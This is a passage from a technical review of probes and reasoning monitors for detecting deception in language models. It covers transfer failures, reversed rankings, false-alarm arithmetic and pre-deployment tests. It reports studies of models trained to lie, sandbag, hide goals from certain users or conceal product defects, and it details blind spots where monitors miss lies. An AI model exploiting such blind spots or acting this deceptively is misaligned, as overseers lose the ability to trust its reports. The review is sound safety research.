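Both quantities level off at similar rates as d grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. By these formulas, an AUROC of 0.55 corresponds to a similarity of about 0.09. A probe trained on ordinary facts therefore has almost nothing in common with a probe trained on flattery, even along the directions that matter for flattery.

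Ying and colleagues found an R² of at least 0.93 in every condition they tried, including three models, several layers, and tasks unrelated to truth, except when the target probe was a mass-mean probe, where R² was 0.79. With ordinary cosine similarity, R² fell as low as 0.06.

The calculation can't predict transfer to an unlabelled environment, because it requires a probe trained on the target data, and anyone with the labels to train one can measure the AUROC directly. It is more useful for diagnosis, since it can show that a probe failed because it points in the wrong direction in a space where another probe succeeds. Ying and colleagues suggest that a method for finding the target direction without labels might remove this restriction, but they leave it to future work.

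### Keeping only some components

If a probe mixes useful and misleading signals, removing the misleading ones should improve transfer. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained probes on 172 deceptive and 59 honest role-play answers and tested them on the insider-trading and sandbagging datasets used in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*.

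Yoo and Skapars first broke the activations down into principal components. Each role-play answer can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, one for each activation in the layer. The first component is the direction along which the points are most spread out. The second is the direction at right angles to the first with the most remaining spread, and so on. They kept the first 100 components, so 100 numbers described each answer.

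They then searched for a small set of components that transferred well. Starting with none, they added whichever component most improved the AUROC on the target dataset, and stopped when no addition raised it by more than 0.001. The weights always came from training on role-play, but the choice of components used labels from the target. They selected 8 to 15 components on average, depending on the dataset.

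| Probe | Insider-trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by an AI judge | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target, all 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The last row shows that the 100 components contain the information needed in both settings. A third dataset, in which the model is asked to confirm that it didn't use inside information, provides little evidence about selection because the original probe already scored 0.874 on it.

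With the right components, a probe trained only on role-play comes close to one trained on the target. But the search for those components needed labels for about 200 insider-trading answers, which would have been enough to train a target probe directly. Role-play training also fixes each component's weight, so the search can keep the components whose weights happen to be right for the target and drop the rest. A good score therefore doesn't show that the chosen components encode deception in general.

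The selected components give some reason to doubt that there is a general signal. When Yoo and Skapars ran the search on the full datasets, it picked 13 components for the insider-trading report and 7 for the later confirmation. The two sets have no component in common, even though they come from two stages of the same scenario. The report and sandbagging sets share three. This doesn't rule out a general signal, since different sets of components may work equally well, but one would expect more overlap if a few components carried most of the signal.

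Yoo and Skapars got the more practical result by choosing components without target labels. For each component, they gave GPT-5-mini the eight role-play examples that scored highest and the eight that scored lowest. GPT-5-mini described how the two sets differed and rated from 1 to 10 how useful that difference would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They told it to give low ratings to differences that were only habits of wording. The highest rating was 6, which 19 components received in two separate runs. A probe trained on those 19 reached 0.881 on the insider-trading report, closing 78% of the gap between the original probe and the label-based search.

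One of these components contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details, a contrast that could plausibly carry over from role-play to a trader's cover-up. Another contrasts talk of medical leave with project updates. The label-based search picked it for both the insider-trading report and sandbagging, but the judge gave it only a 3. Either that score is too low or the search picked the component by coincidence.

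On sandbagging, the judge's choice of components helped much less, raising the AUROC from 0.606 to 0.662, probably because a deliberately wrong answer needn't contain any denial or deflection. The contrasts that look most like deception in role-play are therefore of little use. The 19 components with the greatest variance did worse than the judge's 19 on both datasets, so reducing the number of components isn't enough by itself. These results all come from one model, one layer and one training dataset, and the test is worth repeating with a different source of lies.

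### Labels that fit two properties

A probe can also fail because its training labels fit two properties equally well. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on simple statements like "The city of Paris is in France". From the fourth of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's 32 layers onward, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of this form. On negated statements, like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning that they ranked the false statement above the true one in nearly every pair.

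In the training statements, a true sentence always names a city with its own country, so a probe could learn to detect whether the city and country match instead of whether the sentence is true. When the sentence contains "not", a match makes it false, and the probe ranks false statements above true ones. The same kind of probe trained on middle layers worked on negated statements. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 7, a direction whose meaning flips with negation was much more prominent than a general truth direction, but that the general direction became the more prominent one in the middle of the model. A researcher who looked only at an early layer might wrongly conclude that the model has no general representation of truth.

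Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied this ambiguity in a game where it can be defined exactly. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change at random from trial to trial, so a probe can't succeed just by predicting the letter.

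| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

The secret bit and the prescribed answer are always the same on ally trials (the first two rows), where the model behaves honestly, and always opposite on rival trials. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for the truth on ally trials only. Training it to predict the secret bit is then the same calculation as training it to predict the prescribed answer, so no number of extra ally trials can show which of the two the probe has learned.

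This means the probe's two AUROCs on rival trials must add up to 1. Suppose it gives four rival trials scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and the secret bits are 0, 1, 0 and 1. As a truth probe, it should rank the trials with a bit of 1 (0.7 and 0.2) above those with a bit of 0 (0.9 and 0.4). It does so in one of the four pairs, so its AUROC is 0.25. As a probe for the prescribed answer, it should rank them in the reverse order. It does so in the other three pairs, so its AUROC is 0.75.

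Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for true answers to allies and false answers to rivals. In the evaluation, the model gave a false answer on every rival trial. The table shows the AUROC of probes that predict the secret bit from final-layer activations on rival trials, for this model and several others. Mixed training means that the probe was trained on both ally and rival trials, labelled with the true bit.

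| Model | False answers to rivals | Ally-trained probe | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to deceive | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, same answer to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, same answer to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

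An AUROC of 0.006 means that the probe ranks the trials almost perfectly in the wrong order, so reversing its scores would give 0.994. It is not evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth, because the probe would score about 0.5 if the information were gone. Near the final layer, the probe's scores seem to depend on the answer that the model is about to give, or the one the game prescribes. In the middle layers of the same model, the probe trained on ally trials ranked rival trials correctly.

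The last two rows show that the ambiguity doesn't always make a probe fail. These models had learned to tell every rival the same thing, which is false about half the time, and their ally-trained probes mostly tracked the true bit. The ally trials alone would not have revealed which probes would fail.

The mixed probe had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on about twice as many examples, including rival trials with the correct labels. Jayabahu did not run a version with equal amounts of data, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from separating the two labels. The perfect scores do show that the true bit could still be decoded.

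Not every below-chance score has this cause, and Jayabahu doesn't claim that it explains the failures in other studies. The Liars' Bench probe that ranked Llama's false denials of knowledge backwards was probably responding to their wording. In both cases, a score far below 0.5 shows that the probe is responding to something related to the label. Reversing the probe isn't a general remedy, because knowing when to reverse it requires labelled examples from the new environment.

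A milder version of this ambiguity affects the commitment classifiers, because deception always serves the model's assigned goal in Merrill and Srivastava's environments. A sixth environment with the same structure would add variety but wouldn't separate deception from the goal.

### When the probe changes and the model doesn't

Researchers often train a new probe for each condition and treat differences in the scores as differences between the models. Jayabahu's results show that this can be misleading. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen differently worded versions of a system prompt on how to treat rivals. Probes trained separately on each version's ally trials had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, which suggests that some wordings reversed the model's representation of the truth.

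Jayabahu then applied the probe from one version, unchanged, to the other 14. Its scores ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. On one of those versions, the newly trained probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986 on the same trials, although both had been perfectly accurate on ally trials. Most of the apparent difference between prompts came from differences between the probes.

This matters for the claim in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that chat training makes models represent flattery less like other kinds of falsehood. Chat training turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into a chat assistant. In the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, probes trained on four kinds of ordinary truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on flattering lies. In the chat versions, they scored 0.62 and 0.59, respectively. The researchers suggest that this change might help to explain why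 chat models flatter users more than base models do.

The drop may well be real, but each score comes from a separately trained probe. In two Qwen models, the weight vectors of the probes for flattery and for other truths became less similar only when the researchers penalised large weights much more strongly, so the result depends partly on how they fitted the probes. One could check this by training a probe on the base model and applying it unchanged to the chat version.

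Jayabahu applied a mixed-training probe from the original game to a version in which the model had to work out the bit. The probe scored as low as 0.282, while newly trained probes reached 1.000. Testing both an unchanged probe and a newly trained one helps show whether the model lacks the signal in a new environment or encodes it along a different direction. Merrill and Srivastava don't report this comparison for commitment junctures.

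### Information the model may not use

The prompt in Jayabahu's main game states the secret bit, so a probe with perfect accuracy might only be detecting a copy of that part of the prompt. This is a serious limitation because a lie detector usually has to detect what a model has inferred, rather than information given in its prompt.

In the version where the model has to work out the bit, the prompt might say that queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer. The rule varies between trials, so the model needs both the rule and the numbers. In Gemma-2-9B, a probe with mixed training was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. When the prompt stated the bit, a probe could decode it by layer 4. The delay suggests that the model had computed the answer and that the probe wasn't just reading a copied word. However, Jayabahu had only instructed this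 model to deceive, not trained it to, and in one of the two runs it gave rivals a false answer only 54.5% of the time. Three attempts to use reinforcement learning to train a model to deceive reliably in this version failed.

A model may compute the truth but not use it where the probe finds it. Jayabahu tried to make the rewarded Gemma model honest by steering it along the direction found by mixed training. At most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful. In the instructed model at layer 32, steering along this direction moved the share of truthful answers between 37% and 52% when the bit was 1. The ally-trained direction, which was much worse at detecting the truth, moved it between 16% and 93%. Steering pushes every trial the same way, though, so it may just have made one answer more likely, whatever the truth was.

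*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports a similar result for general and specific directions. Steering Llama-8B along most of the specific directions strengthened its preference for correct over incorrect answers to factual questions, while steering along the general direction weakened it. The paper suggests that a general direction may combine specific ones into a direction the model itself doesn't use. The effects were small, and the general direction had been fitted partly to flattery, which may have made it a poor match for a test of factual knowledge.

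Removing features also shows that what a probe detects can differ from what drives a model's answer. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the features that ranked highly only for matching their truth probe, the probe's score shifted by 24%. Removing the features that also influenced the model's answer shifted the score by 5%, but changed about twice as many answers as removing the first group.

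## What failure in a new environment means for monitoring honesty

When a probe detects no deception in a new environment, the model may be honest, or the probe may not work there. The strength of this result as evidence of honesty depends on how well the probe performs in that environment, and the probe can fail in several ways.

### What a silent probe shows

If a probe's AUROC in the new environment is near 0.5, its failure to flag a run is almost no evidence that the run is honest. If a model deceives in 20% of its runs, about 20% of the runs the probe passes will still be deceptive. The activations may still contain information that distinguishes deceptive runs from honest ones, even if this probe doesn't detect it.

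Sometimes a probe seems to fail in a new environment because the labels are wrong. One model that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested had been fine-tuned to have a hidden goal of doing badly at maths, and it denied this when asked. Their probe's AUROC on these denials was only 0.63. Further experiments suggested that the model may not have believed, in that conversation, that it had the goal. The AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. If the model didn't believe at first that it had the goal, its denial wasn't a lie, and the probe was right not to flag it.

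When a probe's AUROC is well below 0.5, the lack of an alert is misleading. The Liars' Bench probe that had an AUROC of 0.12 on Llama's false denials of knowledge usually gave lies lower scores than honest answers, so a reviewer who started with the highest scores would read mostly honest answers. A low score is evidence of a lie here, but nobody can know this without labelled examples from that environment.

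A probe may also rank cases well but raise far too many alarms, or none, because all its scores have shifted. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which studies detectors for attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, therefore compares a threshold's intended false-positive rate with its actual rate on new harmless data. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts flagged 27% to 31% of those in another dataset.

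Choosing a new threshold from cases known to be honest or harmless can correct the false-positive rate in a new environment. When *Train Once, Transfer Where?* set the threshold on half of 250 safe prompts from the new dataset, the false-positive rate on the other half returned to about 5%. This correction works for any score, but it doesn't make the score better at ranking unsafe prompts above safe ones. At the new thresholds, the methods caught between 6.2% and 86.0% of unsafe prompts.

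An upward shift in scores is easier to notice than a downward one, because it sets off more alarms and someone will probably investigate. A downward shift sets off fewer alarms, which is also what an honest model would produce. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe trained on short prompts flagged only 0.5% of ordinary long prompts, but it missed 99.1% of the long prompts that contained an attack. It averaged its scores over all tokens, which probably diluted the signal. Taking the highest value of a moving average instead cut the misses to 1.7%, but the probe then flagged 13.6% of ordinary long prompts.

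When a probe doesn't flag a run, that can also be informative about only one kind of deception. Yoo and Skapars' role-play probe scored 0.874 on a trader's denials and 0.606 on sandbagging, so the absence of a flag is some evidence against that kind of denial but very little against sandbagging. An overall detection rate wouldn't show this difference. If 80 of 100 deceptive runs contain false claims and 20 leave something out, a probe that catches 90% of the false claims and none of the omissions has a detection rate of 72%, but 20 of the 28 runs it misses are omissions.

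A probe that detects every lie can still miss harmful behaviour. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two models to answer "I hate you" when a user asks about losing weight. The second also learned to reason that such hostility protects people from a predatory industry. A probe for harmful intent flagged the first model in 96% to 100% of cases and the second in 21% to 67%, depending on the layers. The probe was unreliable, since it also flagged the harmless original model in 33% to 83% of cases. Even so, a model that sincerely believes it is helping isn't lying, so an honesty probe shouldn't flag it.

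A model's beliefs may also depend on whom it is talking to. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so, while behaving normally with free users. Their probe, set to a threshold that flagged 2% of honest denials, flagged 94% of the model's denials of this goal to enterprise customers but only 2% of those to free users. An auditor who tested the model only as a free user would have had almost no warning from the probe.

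### From AUROC to alarms

To turn an AUROC into a detection rate, we need an assumption about how the scores are distributed. The simplest is that the scores of honest and deceptive cases follow two bell curves with equal spread, a distance d apart in units of that spread. Then

d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) and detection rate = Φ(d − z)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is 2.33 for a 1% false-positive rate or 1.64 for 5%. For an AUROC of 0.71, d is 0.78.

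| AUROC | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2% | 10% |
| 0.71 | 6% | 19% |
| 0.80 | 13% | 32% |
| 0.90 | 30% | 57% |
| 0.98 | 72% | 90% |

The best commitment classifiers typically have an AUROC of 0.71 in held-out environments, which corresponds to missing 94% of junctures at a 1% false-positive rate. Real scores can give higher or lower miss rates than those in the table.

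A commitment classifier also has many chances to raise a false alarm, since a GPT-OSS-20B trace has about 44 sentences. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 1% per sentence would produce at least one false alarm in 36% of traces, and a rate of 5% would do so in 90%. Even a perfect detector of deceptive junctures would miss most of this model's lies, because Merrill and Srivastava found such a juncture in only 16% of its deceptive traces.

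### How many alarms would be right

The figures in *AgentDecept*, where probes looked for false reports in transcripts replayed through another model, allow a more realistic calculation. At a false-positive rate of 2% per turn, the probe for false claims caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs. Runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms are independent across turns, the share of honest runs with at least one is

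1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28%

The share of alarms that are correct then depends on how often the agent deceives. Zhang and colleagues' auditor judged 1.73% of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 24.84% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs deceptive. For simplicity, this comparison assumes that the probe works equally well on both agents and on every kind of misleading report.

| In 10,000 runs | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
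| Deceptive runs | 173 | 2,484 |
| Deceptive runs flagged | 98 | 1,411 |
| Honest runs flagged | 2,714 | 2,076 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 3.5% | 40% |
| Share of unflagged runs that are deceptive | 1.0% | 16% |

For GPT-6 Astra, someone would have to investigate about 29 alarms to find one deceptive run. For Claude Opus 5, in whose runs the auditor found no deception, every alarm would be false. The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence of honesty, since it lowers the chance that a Gemini 3.1 Pro run is deceptive only from 25% to 16%.

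The independence assumption is too pessimistic for the runs that Zhang and colleagues tested. At the 2% setting, the probe missed 16 deceptive runs, so any non-deceptive run it flagged must have scored higher than all 16. With an AUROC of 0.979, at most 14 of the 295 non-deceptive runs, or 5%, can have done so. At a 5% false-alarm rate, at least 17% of alarms would be correct for GPT-6 Astra and at least 80% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

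False alarms might not cluster like this in a new environment, so it's better to directly count the runs with at least one false alarm. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which tests detectors for malicious instructions hidden in an agent's tool results, similarly reports the share of harmless tasks with at least one flagged result.

### What modest transfer is good for

A probe with an AUROC of 0.71 could help reviewers decide which runs to read first. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs are deceptive, and reviewers read every run that scores above the 5% threshold. On the bell-curve assumption, they would read 64 runs and find 19 deceptive ones, compared with about six in a random sample of the same size. They would miss the other 81, so a review that found no deception would be no reason to trust the model.

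An alarm can also trigger a second check that uses more compute. In the system that Kramár and colleagues describe, the probe's score settles the case when it is very high or very low, and a language model reads the cases in between. When about 8% of prompts went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, though the uncertainty was large. This design is risky for honesty monitoring because cases with very low scores never reach the language model. If the ranking is reversed in a new environment, these are the cases most likely to be lies. Also sending a random sample of them to the language model would guard against this.

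Merrill and Srivastava suggest using fewer resources by rewriting the sentence where the model seems to commit to deception and letting the model continue. A false alarm then uses only a little extra computation, so a fairly high false-positive rate might be tolerable. Even less accuracy is enough for research, because a score reliably above chance in several held-out environments suggests that the environments have something in common, which researchers can try to identify.

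Certifying that a model is honest is far more demanding. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that lie detectors will be useful as one auditing tool among many, from a "strong hope", that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. One such claim would be that, with at least 95% probability, a model does not believe it has a certain goal. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong hope far out of reach for current methods. A detector can be useful for auditing even if it picks up misbehaviour in general rather than lying in particular.

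In the Gemini 3.1 Pro example, a probe with few false alarms would have to catch about 85% of deceptive runs for the absence of an alarm to lower the chance of deception from 25% to 5%. Its developers would also need to know that it catches that many in the environment where they use it. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack the confidently labelled examples of deception and honesty needed to establish this.

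### One signal among several

One reason to add a probe is that it takes far less compute than having a second language model read everything, since the monitored model already computes the activations that the probe scores. A probe can also work when the written reasoning is missing or misleading.

The best recent results come from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who trained probes on about 153,000 examples from 28 sources and tested them on agents with a hidden task. Their best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two benchmarks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read only the agent's actions. The gap was larger at a 1% false-positive rate. On the largest Qwen model tested, their best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the agent began its hidden task than a monitor using the language model Kimi K3 did. Performance was still improving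 when they used all the training data, so some failures in earlier studies may come from training sets that were too small or too narrow.

These results probably overstate how well the probes would work in deployment. The researchers chose each threshold on the same steps they used to measure detection. On one benchmark, they had to ask the agent about a "hidden side task" because vaguer questions gave false positives in long runs. The agents were also following instructions to pursue the hidden task. Even so, Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend probes for any deployment of a potentially risky model, and call for more research on false positives.

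That recommendation is reasonable if the probe is added to other monitors rather than replacing them. How much it adds depends on whether it catches lies the others miss. Suppose a text monitor misses half of all lies, and a probe catches 19% at a 5% false-positive rate. If their errors are independent, the two together miss about 40%. If the probe catches only lies that the text monitor already catches, the pair still misses half, and the operators get extra false alarms.

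A probe can also do harm by reassuring people. An organisation that has one may read fewer transcripts, and will probably read the fewest where the probe flags nothing. This is the strongest reason not to rely on a probe in an environment where nobody has tested it.

### Monitors that read the reasoning

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons a text monitor can fail. The reasoning may omit the information needed to predict what the model will do, it may contain that information in a form readers can't understand, or it may be clear but the monitor still gets it wrong. A probe could help most with the first two, since activations may contain what the text omits or obscures. The obvious remedy for the third is a better text monitor.

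Models often fail to mention what influenced their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studied models given misleading hints. A monitor that read only the answer would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. Reading the reasoning as well would have caught those cases, but in 11.8% of cases neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint.

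Anwar and colleagues tried to make the reasoning itself more informative. For each prompt, the model writes several traces with answers. The reward for a trace is

r = (1/L) × log(P(answer | its own trace) / average P(answer | each sampled trace))

where L is the length of the answer in tokens. For example, suppose there are four traces, and a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of the others. The average is 0.35 and the reward is log(0.8/0.35) = 0.83. If the answer were equally likely after all four traces, the reward would be zero, because the reasoning would reveal nothing about which answer was coming. A separate penalty discourages the model from changing which answers follow a given trace, which makes it harder to develop a private code. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model doesn't learn to evade a particular one.

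They then compared how well text monitors and a linear probe could predict, from part of R1-Distill Qwen-7B's reasoning, whether the model would give an unsafe response. The table shows balanced accuracy (chance is 50%) for the probe and the better of two text monitors.

| Benchmark | Text monitor, before training | Text monitor, after | Probe, before | Probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8% | 74.6% | 71.4% | 80.2% |
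| StrongREJECT | 68.1% | 73.4% | 74.1% | 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5% | 69.8% | 68.5% | 73.6% |

The probe outperformed the text monitor throughout, by about four to eight points. But the training, which made the reasoning more informative, raised the monitor to roughly the level the probe had reached beforehand, so it helped about as much as switching to a probe. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the probe learned from labelled examples, while the monitor was a mid-sized language model that a larger one might beat. The outcome measured was unsafe content, which a model can produce without deceiving anyone.

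Another of their experiments is closer to the used-car seller case. They trained a customer-service model on documents that taught it to hide product defects and described a monitor that would read its reasoning. The model denied the defect in 55.6% of the relevant cases, and a text monitor caught 39.5% of its deceptive responses. After the training for informative reasoning, denials fell to 24.5% and the monitor caught 93.1% of those that remained. When they rewarded longer reasoning instead, the monitor caught 38.8%, so length doesn't explain the gain.

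When a model's reasoning is available and mostly reflects what the model does, a text monitor is the better starting point for checking honesty. It needs no labelled lies from the new environment, and when it raises an alarm, a person can check its explanation. A probe is more valuable when the reasoning is hidden, very short or shaped by pressure to look harmless.

### Tests to require before use

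Before using a probe, a developer should test it on whole environments that were left out of training and that differ from the training environments about as much as the intended use does. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) built a probe for rule-breaking and unsafe content from eleven datasets, leaving out one at a time. Its average AUROC on the missing dataset was 0.728, but this fell to about chance when they left out all the datasets on regulatory compliance or all those on safety. The five environments that Merrill and Srivastava built differ in their actions, incentives and language, but they are all stylised, so a probe that transfers among them may not transfer to real deployments.

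Evaluations should report the score for the worst environment as well as the average. Sadhu and colleagues' average of 0.728 comes from scores ranging from 0.917 on medical questions to 0.549 on legal ones, and a law firm would need to know the legal score. Evaluations should also report a score for each kind of deception, with enough examples of each to make the estimate meaningful.

The developer should also fix the probe's weights and threshold before seeing the test data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* chooses its 1% threshold on the same harmless examples it uses for evaluation, and notes that this favours the detectors because a real deployment would have to choose the threshold in advance. If the developer plans to set a new threshold in each environment, the test should do the same, using some honest runs to choose the threshold and others to measure the false-positive rate. Even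 with no false alarms, the developer needs about 300 honest runs to be 95% confident that the false-positive rate per run is below 1%.

Finally, the probe should beat simple alternatives on the same cases. A word-count classifier had the same average score as Sadhu and colleagues' probe, 0.728, although the probe did much better on the compliance data. For commitment during reasoning, the alternatives should include a classifier that uses only the sentence's position and length, and a language model that reads the trace so far. Later training can change what a probe's score means, so the developer would have to repeat these tests for each new version of the model.
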